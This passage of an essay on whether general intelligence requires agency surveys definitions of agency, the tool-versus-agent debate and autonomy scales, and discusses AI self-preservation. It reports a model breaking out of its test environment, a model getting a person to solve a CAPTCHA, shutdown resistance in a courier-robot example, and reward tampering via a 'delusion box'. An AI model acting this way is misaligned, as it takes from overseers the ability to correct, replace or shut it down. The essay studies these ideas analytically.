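- Its actions affect what it will sense in the future.

Under the first part, whether a system is an agent depends on where it is. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one. The system must also sense and act on its own, without anyone else feeding it input or interpreting its output.

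A payroll program fails this definition for two reasons. The payslips it prints do not normally affect what it reads next, even if one counts reading people's hours as sensing and printing payslips as acting. It also runs once and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that does the same job by correcting mistakes as a person types "might well be an agent".

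A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it senses the temperature and switches on the heater, which warms the room and changes what the thermostat senses next. A bacterium also meets the definition. Franklin and Graesser accept both results as a risk of defining agents so broadly, and suggest adding requirements to pick out more useful classes of agent.

Franklin and Graesser say an agent's "own agenda" can consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals "designed in by some other agent". By their definition, the greenhouse robot's three lines of code count as its own agenda, even though a programmer wrote them.

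Russell and Norvig define an agent even more loosely, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent, including a payroll program. Russell and Norvig might accept this, because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for separating agents from non-agents. But then the definition doesn't help decide whether an AGI must be an agent, since any machine that answers questions would be one.

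### A stricter definition

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that definitions like these rely on unexplained notions of action and goal. It sets three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system marks the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually making its own membrane. A robot is a single thing only because bolts hold its parts together and an observer finds it useful to treat them as one. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that identity that depends on an observer leads to a regress, since the observer must be an individual too, and so on until one reaches something that defines itself. This argument seems to prove only that some individuals must define themselves, not that every agent must.

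Asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what happens. Spending energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird spends very little and is still doing something. Comparing movements is no better, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for a change in the conditions of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, with *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of the environment,

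d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*Q* is the set of conditions under which the system and environment affect each other, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third, which holds only for a limited time, introduces the asymmetry because the system's own state changes *p*, one of the conditions in *Q*. For example, the diver uses their muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, which is awkward for a test that is supposed to work without an observer's judgement.

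Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, for example, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because no such standard applies to it. When a mother cat warms a kitten, the standard comes from the kitten's needs, but the mother performs the action.

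Under this account, a thermostat no longer counts as an agent, because it is the householder who cares whether the room is at 20 degrees, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only satisfy norms imposed from outside are not models of agency. That would include a program trained to maximise a score set by its designers.

The greenhouse robot is a harder case because one of its values is to keep its battery charged. It has to move to charge and needs charge to move, and this small loop of mutually sustaining processes is something like what the stricter definition requires. However, a robot with a flat battery stays intact, and someone can recharge it months later. Most of its parts do not depend on the loop, whereas a bacterium that stops working falls apart. The robot therefore probably fails the stricter definition, though less clearly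 than the thermostat does.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Greenhouse robot | Agent | Agent | Probably not an agent |
| AlphaZero during a game | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Agent | Agent | Agent |
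| Digger wasp, dog or person | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Every artificial system in the table fails the strictest definition, but not because it is artificial. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They suggest that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also supply an agent's norms, which they see as an opportunity for robotics.

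### Being an agent does not imply generality

None of the three definitions mentions breadth. Franklin and Graesser list nine properties that people associate with agents, but only four follow from their definition: responding to changes in good time, controlling one's own actions, having goals, and running continuously. Learning is optional, and so is flexibility, which they define as acting without a script.

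One of the older definitions of "agent" that Franklin and Graesser collected requires narrowness. Researchers at Apple wrote in 1994 that agents are dedicated to a specific purpose, and that this distinguishes them from large programs with many functions. Franklin and Graesser doubt that a specific purpose is essential, but the definition would make no sense if "agent" already implied generality.

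The stricter definition doesn't require general intelligence either. A bacterium satisfies all three conditions, yet Barandiaran and colleagues note that it has no access to its own movement through space. As it swims, it registers only whether the concentration of some chemical is rising or falling. So even if someone proved that the greenhouse robot was an agent by this definition, it would be no closer to being an AGI.

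### Could a general intelligence be only a tool?

The converse question, whether a general intelligence must be an agent, has produced a much longer argument. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI, argues that it need not be. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

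*Tools versus agents* describes both a tool and an agent as first calculating which action would do most to achieve some objective, given the data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in most or all modern software, so a program that could be run as an agent could be run as a tool instead. He thought it was a category error to say that such a tool wants anything, and he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

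*Tools want to become agents* raises a difficulty for his first premise, that calculating can be cleanly separated from acting. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan that its resources allow. The tool is one of those resources and may be better at many jobs than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let it do them. The company can refuse, so this doesn't prove that every tool will become an agent. But a company that generally follows the tool's advice because it is good will have trouble explaining why it rejects this recommendation.

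The second premise is that a system which only displays its results has no goal. The writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google Maps is an odd example of this. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic. If it sends thousands of cars down a side street and then detects the resulting jam, it is affecting what it later senses. It also runs continuously. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, it could lack only an agenda, and if keeping a room at 20 degrees is an agenda, then finding the fastest route surely is too.

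Karnofsky's tool is therefore probably an agent in the weak sense, but it can't carry out its own plans without a person's approval. Having that power is what makes something an agent in the sense that matters in the rest of the dispute. A machine without it could still meet some definitions of AGI. Most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, for example, only require answers. OpenAI's definition would exclude such a machine because it isn't "highly autonomous".

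Eric Drexler reached a related conclusion in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described general intelligence as a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job. Some of these services develop new ones, and no single agent has to run the whole collection. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected narrow tools to prevail economically despite the benefits of agency. He didn't deny that agents would exist or could be dangerous, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying he assumes that concerns about them are important.

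Drexler's picture requires counting a collection as a general intelligence, which the AGI Society was reluctant to do for GPT-6 Astra. If AGI has to be a single system, Drexler has described a way to get the benefits of AGI without building AGI. If a collection can qualify, its members need not be agents in Karnofsky's sense, but something has to pass each job to the right service and notice when the result is wrong. Whether that coordinator is an agent depends on how much of this work people do themselves.

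The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes being an agent from being goal-directed. A system might act on the world and still have no long-term aim of its own. For example, it could take instructions from a person each morning and plan only for that day. Or it could help its user with whatever the user is trying to do, and change goals when the user does. Shah finds it more accurate to say that the second system pursues "whatever goal the user has" than that it pursues any particular goal. It would have little reason to gather resources or protect itself except where that served the user.

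People are the clearest example of general intelligence, and they pursue goals. Shah regards this as weak evidence about AGI, because it is a sample of one and evolution is an unusual design process. Animals such as octopuses enlarge the sample somewhat, but evolution produced them too.

Shah also suggests building a system that imitates a person instead of pursuing an objective. But people pursue goals, and to imitate them well in an unfamiliar situation, the system would have to work out what would serve those goals there. That seems to require the same kind of reasoning as a goal-directed agent uses. A similar objection could apply to the helpful assistant, whose fixed goal might be to help. Shah concedes that "goal-directed" may not be the right term for the property that such systems lack, and thinks developers will tend to build goal-directed systems by default because people naturally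 describe tasks as goals.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern gives two reasons why agents will displace tools, one economic and one about intelligence.

The economic reason is that the person who approves each action is slow. If this person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so improving the program can at most double the overall speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007, including mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

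This argument holds only if the overseer does more harm than good. That became true in chess, but a hospital might well accept slower decisions so that a doctor is responsible for them. Gwern agrees that law, fear of disaster and unusual circumstances could slow or stop the change in some places. The argument is also about what people will choose to build. If everybody preferred agents, a general intelligence that was only a tool would be rare or unprofitable, but it would still be a general intelligence.

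Gwern's second reason is that an agent can always choose only to communicate, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. So the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern calls this a "trivial proof" and says it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

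These are substantial assumptions. Gwern admits that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", so a particular tool could easily be better than a particular agent on the same budget. Even if the best tool is somewhat worse than the best agent, it may still do enough things well enough to count as general.

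Gwern also explains why acting should help with learning. A system that can choose its own data needs much less of it. Suppose a chemist knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find its melting point to the nearest degree. Each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, the chemist will need about a thousand tests. A chemist who picks them can test 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about ten. In general, reaching an error of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* random tests but only log(1/*ε*) chosen ones.

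This is a real advantage, but a tool can have much of it. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the machine, such as choosing which part of a photograph to examine or how long to work on a hard problem, and Karnofsky's proposal doesn't rule these out. A tool could also recommend the next melting test to the chemist, who would carry it out and report back. That would be slow, and it would be hopeless for a robot hand that has to try thousands of grips before it succeeds. So the argument is strongest for skills that a machine can learn only through extensive practice in the world.

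Gwern's best evidence is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength at Go by predicting the moves in records of human games, and surpassed people only after playing against itself. Those games against itself took place entirely inside a computer and affected nobody. AlphaGo is a good argument for learning by trial and error, but a designer could train a program this way and then use it only to suggest moves.

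### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI made a different kind of argument. He claimed that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things, in a purely behavioural sense of "want" that implies nothing about feelings. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to keep finding new routes to the same result.
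3. A system that keeps finding new routes to a result wants that result, in the behavioural sense.

Someone organising a wedding, for example, may find that the hall has flooded or the caterer has gone bankrupt. A list of instructions written in advance would no longer help, and the organiser would have to look for a replacement. A machine that did the same would be behaving as if it wanted the wedding to take place.

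The first premise is plausible for work in the world, and it also seems to hold for long pieces of pure thought, since a mathematician's first approach to a hard proof usually fails. One could resist the second premise by having a person deal with each obstacle, as Karnofsky would, but then the person and the machine do the long task together, and the machine does only the short parts.

The third premise is a definition of "wanting", which limits what the conclusion can prove. A system can want a result in this sense even if it pursues the result only because a user asked for it and drops it as soon as the user says so. The definition doesn't require a lasting final goal or specify where the goal came from. Shah's system that plans for one day at a time would want things in Soares's sense every day, possibly different things each day. If a general intelligence must be able to manage long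 tasks without help, it must be able to want things in this sense, but it need not have built-in values.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI systems will become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend this. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block machines. In both cases, the model found a way around an obstacle to complete a task, so the examples are better evidence of persistence than of goals that outlast the task.

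### Scales of autonomy

Most recent authors treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale describes how people use a system. At level 1 the system is a tool that automates small parts of a person's work. At level 2 it is a consultant that contributes when asked, at level 3 an equal collaborator, and at level 4 an expert that leads while a person gives guidance. They call it an agent only at level 5, where it is fully autonomous. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one, so they could use even a superhuman AGI only as a consultant. Aguilera Briones notes that autonomy on this scale describes how people and the system interact and is not a condition for the system's other ratings.

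*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes the opposite view and requires both high autonomy and high generality for "Full AGI". Its own figures, however, suggest a reason to keep autonomy and generality separate. Fixed automation, the lowest level, has an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the next level, for language models that run as agents, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. Following a script without help is evidently easy for a machine, so autonomy is impressive only when the work is varied.

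*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At level 2, the user collaborates with the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it does most of the planning and work. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the machine's role, so the same word describes nearly opposite arrangements. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses levels that rise as users give less input and developers write less code in advance. How much developers write matters because a thermostat needs no user for months, yet its makers have decided everything it will do.

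Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1 a system does a single task by itself, and at level 3 it does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight anywhere. They score generality, efficacy and goal complexity separately. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so a small effect on the physical world can count as much as a large effect on a simulated one. Goal complexity rises from pursuing one simple goal to balancing and ordering many subgoals, and at the top level the system can generate its own goals without limit.

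| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but Claude scores far higher on generality. The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. One clear case in each direction is enough to refute the idea that autonomy and generality always rise together, even though the sample is only four systems from a few years ago and the two authors assigned the scores themselves.

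The efficacy scores also bear on Karnofsky's proposal. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 even though it could not touch anything, because it affected the world through the people who read its answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a 0 only to systems that observe and have no effect, which they don't regard as agents. By this standard, a tool's influence can range from none, in which case it isn't an agent, to a great deal, depending on how many people do what it says.

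### Language models as a test case

AI companies use "agent" in another way. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a similar one from Anthropic about language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Franklin and Graesser had pointed out that the word has two common meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in place of somebody else with permission. The second meaning covers a travel agent but not a wild dog, and OpenAI's definition includes it.

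A language model that answers one question is much like the payroll program, since it takes an input, produces an output and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. A conversation is a borderline case, because each reply affects what the user types next, but the model does nothing between replies. When developers run the same model in a loop, it reads files, changes them, checks the results and chooses its next step, and it can continue for a long time. It then satisfies all five parts of Franklin and Graesser's definition, provided that a task set by a user counts as an agenda, as they allow. As with the spell checker, an agent and a program that isn't an agent can do the same job.

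So whether a language model is an agent depends on how someone has set it up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles in different environments and with different tools. Running the model in a loop does not change its knowledge of chemistry or Portuguese, but it lets the system finish more tasks, because some take too many steps to complete in one reply. A definition of AGI that includes such tasks will require the loop, or a user who prompts the model through each step.

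This history partly supports each side of the tool dispute. The first general-purpose language models only answered prompts, much as Karnofsky expected, and they got most of their breadth from text that people had already written. This counts against the idea that a machine needs to act in the world to become general. A reader commenting on *AGI isn’t just a technology* complains that nobody in the field predicted such a large gap between intelligence and agency, and writes that these models "react to stimuli, then go silent again".

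Another commenter replies that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". They learned from text written by people with goals, so they learned to write as such people do, including making plans. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to a model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Gwern's economic prediction has held up very well since then, and Karnofsky's two steps proved easier to join than to separate, because sending a model's output to a computer that executes it turns a tool into an agent.

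The two commenters are partly talking about different things. One is looking for a drive to change the world, and the other for the ability to make and carry out plans. Language models plainly have that ability. When run in a loop, they also want things in Soares's behavioural sense, since they try another approach when the first one fails. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) studied agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files, and rated their independence at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The agents had a great deal of freedom to act, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over to a person, as level 3 requires. Newer models may do better.

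A language model is not an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, even when it runs in a loop. It may work for days to repair a company's software, but the company sets the standard for success, and failure does not affect whether the model continues to exist. None of the definitions of AGI considered so far requires a machine to set its own standard.

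## Agents that set their own goals and preserve themselves

Another definition describes an AGI as a self-motivated agent that senses its surroundings, acts on them and preserves itself. The two main sources for this definition suggest it, though neither puts it in quite those words. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that true general intelligence requires agency, and that real agency requires a drive to stay alive. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, describes intelligence in biological terms as "the ability to survive", and suspects that only something like an artificial organism could have the breadth and independence that people want from AGI.

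The greenhouse robot appears to qualify, since it senses, acts and looks after itself. But "self-motivated" can mean at least three things about an agent:

- It acts on its own scale of rewards and penalties, even if a designer wrote the scale.
- It forms new goals.
- Its goals arise from its own need to survive.

### A program with its own rewards

An agent needs little to act on its own rewards, as the planning program ME (Motivated Explorer) shows. *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent* (Liu and Schubert, 2009) calls ME self-motivated because it has "its own metrics of rewards" and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, instead of pursuing one assigned goal regardless of the consequences. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes a fuller version.

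ME moves around a simulated town with a home, a school, a gym, a workplace and a plaza. It gets hungry, thirsty, tired and bored, and fires break out at random. It also doesn't know everything about the town, so it has to ask an adviser called Guru whether the pizza is edible. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It finds the actions that it believes are possible now. Cooking, for instance, requires ingredients, cooking knowledge and being at home.
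2. It looks three actions ahead, with up to five options for the first, four for the second and three for the third. That makes at most 60 sequences.
3. It adds up the rewards and costs that it expects from each sequence, both for the actions and for the situations they lead to.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, notes what has changed, and starts again.

Eating earns ME points equal to four times its hunger level, swimming earns 12 and playing the piano earns 3. Answering a user's question earns 10, plus 50 once the user knows the answer. ME can ignore a question if doing something else would earn more, but Liu and Schubert set the rewards so that it usually prefers to answer.

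ME averaged about 1,261 points over ten runs of 40 actions each. When it chose its actions at random, it lost about 628. Liu and Schubert also altered its expectations so that its only goal was to eat pasta it had cooked itself, and it then collected 193. A pasta run took only about 14 actions, which makes the last comparison a little unfair, but ME still scored more than twice as much per action when it was free to take other opportunities.

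ME also forms new goals, such as buying pasta ingredients, but each serves rewards that someone has already written in. A meal takes at least five actions from when ME sets out for the shop, which is more than it can look ahead. Rewards for intermediate steps must therefore partly guide it, and these also come from whoever sets up the program.

ME loses points when it is hungry, but the program doesn't need food to keep running. If a user changed the formula so that hunger earned points, ME would avoid food as skilfully as it now seeks it, and would run just as well. Its goals therefore don't arise from a need to survive. The greenhouse robot's goals don't either, because although it needs its battery, a programmer gave it the goal of charging it.

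### Why things matter to an organism

The biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" for the way a living system continually produces and repairs its own parts.

Jaeger describes the process in a single cell. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts only under the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The membrane and its gates are made of these same proteins and fats. Each process therefore depends on the others, and if one fails for long enough, they all fail.

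The cell is also precarious because it needs a steady supply of energy and material from outside, which nothing guarantees. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a cell must be open to its surroundings to produce itself, but must close itself off to remain distinct from them. The cell manages this tension by adjusting its membrane to suit its needs and the conditions outside. Sugar is therefore good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone observes it.

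This is what Bruiger means by saying that things matter to organisms but not to machines. The word "matter" doesn't imply feelings. Bruiger and Jaeger both say a system can be an agent in their sense without being conscious.

Di Paolo thinks an artificial system could in principle set its own goals and preserve itself. He imagines a robot that forgets its skills unless it practises them but overheats when it does, so it would constantly have to balance the two risks. If somebody gave it a job, it might ask to do the job later.

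### The argument from survival to general intelligence

Jaeger and Bruiger share most of an argument that only a system of this kind could be generally intelligent. It has four premises:

1. A generally intelligent system must set its own goals and work out what is relevant in situations that nobody has defined for it.
2. It can do this only if some things matter to the system itself.
3. Things matter to a system only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
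4. The existence of an AI program does not depend on what the program does.

If all four are true, no AI program of today's kind can be generally intelligent. Jaeger accepts this conclusion and predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory. Bruiger leaves open whether a tool could have general intelligence.

The first premise is plausible if it is about forming new goals. Jaeger includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among seven characteristics of general intelligence. Bruiger adds a good reason for including it, which is that finding a problem worth solving takes a different skill from solving it. But the seedling-loving polymath has this skill. It might decide on its own to study soil chemistry, then to negotiate for a better water supply. All its new goals serve a final goal that it didn't choose. The argument relies on the next two premises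 to get from this ordinary goal-setting to goals that arise from survival.

Bruiger defends the second premise by arguing that a trainer can use treats to teach a dog because the dog already wants them, whereas rewards "would make no difference" to a system that doesn't value them. This is wrong as a claim about behaviour. Training on wins and losses improved AlphaZero's chess until it was superhuman, even if winning did not matter to it in Bruiger's sense.

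Jaeger's better defence concerns relevance. A chess program works in what he calls a small world, where somebody has defined every possible problem in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must decide what the problem is before they can solve it. They can't decide this by searching, because a search needs limits, and setting the limits requires knowing what is relevant, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Jaeger points out that even a bacterium escapes this regress, because it can tell food from poison. He thinks an algorithm cannot, because nothing is relevant to it.

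The regress is real, but the bacterium escapes it because it inherited mechanisms, produced by evolution, that favour some chemicals over others. Any starting point of this kind stops the regress, and a machine can get one from its designers or its training text. A concern for survival also doesn't help much with many questions of relevance. For example, the need to eat doesn't help a mathematician decide which of three earlier results will be useful in a proof.

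Jaeger also says that an algorithm has access to everything in its world. This isn't true even of ME, which has only partial knowledge of its town and so asks Guru about pizza. Jaeger could reply that the town is still a small world, since Liu and Schubert defined everything in it. He could say the same about the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the best models have now mastered. Epoch's tests on real work give him more support, because the systems had trouble picking out the key findings, which is a failure to judge relevance. However, they still did much of the work well, and Jaeger's argument implies that they should be unable to judge relevance at all.

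The third premise is that nothing can matter to a system unless its own existence is at stake. People are evidence against a simple version of this. Parents care what will happen to their children after their own death, and somebody whose body could never be damaged would presumably still mind losing a friend. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by the benefit to relatives, and a defender of the premise could add that all human concerns grew out of the needs of the body. That may be true, but it explains only how living things came to care about anything and doesn't rule out other ways that a system could.

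For current AI models, Jaeger is right about the fourth premise. Developers can copy, erase and reload them without affecting their performance. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate autopoiesis, but denies that the simulation would have everything that matters about a living system. In a cell, genes carry instructions for making the enzymes that read the genes, so software and hardware are not separate as they are in a computer. To match this, a program would have to build its own hardware. Bruiger doubts that even a self-repairing robot would be enough, because its parts, unlike cells, would not maintain themselves. These are serious obstacles to building an artificial organism, but they are obstacles to AGI only if the second and third premises are true.

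Bruiger also argues that a tool's intelligence really belongs to its programmer. This fits the scripted card player from the discussion of Chollet, but not the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, since no programmer had a solution to put into it. The developers deserve credit for building the model, as teachers do for a good student, but the ability to find the proof was not theirs.

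In the earlier essay *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) went further and called the concept of AGI "self-contradictory". People want a machine that surpasses them without supervision but remains a loyal servant. Those two wishes may well conflict in practice, but they contradict each other only if great breadth requires complete independence, which is the point in dispute.

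### What evolution selected

Every general intelligence known so far wants to go on living, or at least started out that way. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler attributes this to evolution rather than to intelligence itself. Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that failed to look after itself left few descendants, however clever it was, so all of animals' mental abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction.

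Training adjusts a model's internal settings to improve its performance on tasks, and AI researchers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither process selects for the system's own persistence. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, in which people chose dogs for work and company and cattle for docility and milk, which often made the animals less able to survive in the wild.

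Several things that an organism needs are optional for an AI system. It doesn't need to reproduce, because people can copy it. It doesn't need to exist continuously, because people can start it when they have a job for it. Knowledge can also outlast any individual machine. In a fleet of machines that share what they learn, each one benefits from the others' experience, and losing one does the fleet very little harm.

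When a current AI system protects itself, Drexler attributes this to particular conditions, such as training on text by people who wanted to live, and not to intelligence itself.

This is a good explanation of why intelligence and the will to live occur together in nature, but it doesn't quite prove that one can exist without the other. Evolution also selected animals for learning, which does seem to be part of intelligence, so a trait that evolution selected for isn't necessarily separate from intelligence. Showing that the drive to survive is separate requires a capable system that lacks it, or at least a clear description of one. Drexler makes a similar point about the burden of proof. The claim that every sufficiently capable AI will pursue its own ends is universal, so a single workable design without such ends would refute it.

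### Survival as an end and as a means

An agent may also protect itself without valuing its own existence. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any final goal would have a reason to keep running, because it could not achieve the goal if it were shut down. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal that nobody would need to program. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, made the same argument to Quanta Magazine.

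The two kinds of self-preservation lead to different behaviour when a replacement is available. Suppose a courier robot's only final goal is that a parcel should arrive. It has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel itself, but the chance rises to 95% if its operators shut it down and send a newer robot. The old robot should then accept the shutdown, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. Now suppose its designers had also made survival a final goal, worth a tenth as much as the delivery. Carrying on would be worth 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, which is more than 0.95, so the robot would prefer to carry on even though the parcel would be less likely to arrive. If no replacement existed, both versions would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

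Omohundro and Bostrom's argument holds only under two conditions. The first is that the system acts on final goals. Drexler stresses this condition and says many writers forget it and apply the argument to anything intelligent. A system can work out what a goal would require without pursuing it, as a military analyst does with an enemy's plans. The second condition is that the goal is important enough to justify the trouble. Melanie Mitchell objects that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nothing can stop them. That's true, but the person does look both ways before crossing the road to the café. People have many other goals, and coffee isn't worth much to them, so they take only a little care. A machine with only one goal might take much more.

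Di Paolo's account of life leads him to reject the idea that survival is a subgoal. He says a system that really cared about anything would put its own existence before other people's tasks. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, also thinks Omohundro and Bostrom have the order backwards. Freestone argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears, so an AI that put paperclips before its own survival would not last long enough to make many. Freestone concludes that self-perpetuation is the only final goal, and that everything else an organism does is a means to it.

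Freestone admits that the first step is a tautology, and a tautology can't support so strong a conclusion. A hammer has no goals, but it can last for a century because its owners look after it. Likewise, an AI system needs to exist only until its task is done, and its operators can keep it running until then. A commenter on the essay pointed out that many people want sex without wanting children. The aim of a desire may therefore be quite different from its cause. An AI that survives because it satisfies its developers might aim only to satisfy them.

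The greenhouse robot's programmer wanted the robot to avoid damage so that it could keep watering, which makes self-protection a means to the programmer's end. But the programmer wrote "avoid damage" into the code as a separate value. The robot doesn't derive it from anything, and would keep avoiding obstacles even if all the seedlings were dead.

### When seeking reward becomes seeking survival

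A mathematical result seems to support the view that survival comes first. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied ideal agents modelled on AIXI and added two features of real life. The agent has a "delusion box" that can change its observations before it receives them. It can also die, in a sense, because the environment can rewrite its program, as in their later work on embedded agents.

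An agent that wants only reward will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It need not even be certain that the box exists. If *P* is its probability that the box works and *r* is the average reward it would get without using it, Ring and Orseau show that it will start using the box, at the latest, when

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, for example, the threshold is two thirds.

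Once the agent has unlimited reward, the only remaining danger is that something will rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau compare it with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 if it isn't. They assume that the only program that could replace the original is a simpleton that always does the same thing and sets the box to give a reward of 0. They also assume that the agent can falsify its reward and still receive accurate information about the world, so it can see threats coming. An agent that makes the best possible choices then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact. Its score always equals the survival agent's, and since both look equally far ahead, they behave identically.

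Strictly, this result applies only to an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect that an agent that must learn this would end up behaving the same way, but they argue for it without proving it. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent values a signal it can forge and that it loses everything if it loses its program.

Changing what the agent values changes the result. Ring and Orseau considered a knowledge-seeking agent, which has little use for the delusion box because it learns nothing from observations it has made up itself. It still tries to survive so that it can keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal, and they show that it isn't equivalent to the survival agent. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead recommends defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the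 world, not its raw observations. For example, a gardening robot that valued moist seedlings would gain nothing by faking its moisture sensor's reading. It would still have a reason to protect itself, but only so that it could keep the seedlings moist.

An even simpler change can make an agent seek death instead of avoiding it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. No rewards arrive after that, so the agent in effect values death at 0. If it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 each, living is worth 6 and dying 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step worth −0.4 and living worth −4. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks death if it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally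 has no effect on what such an agent does, but here it reverses the agent's preference without changing its ability to predict and plan.

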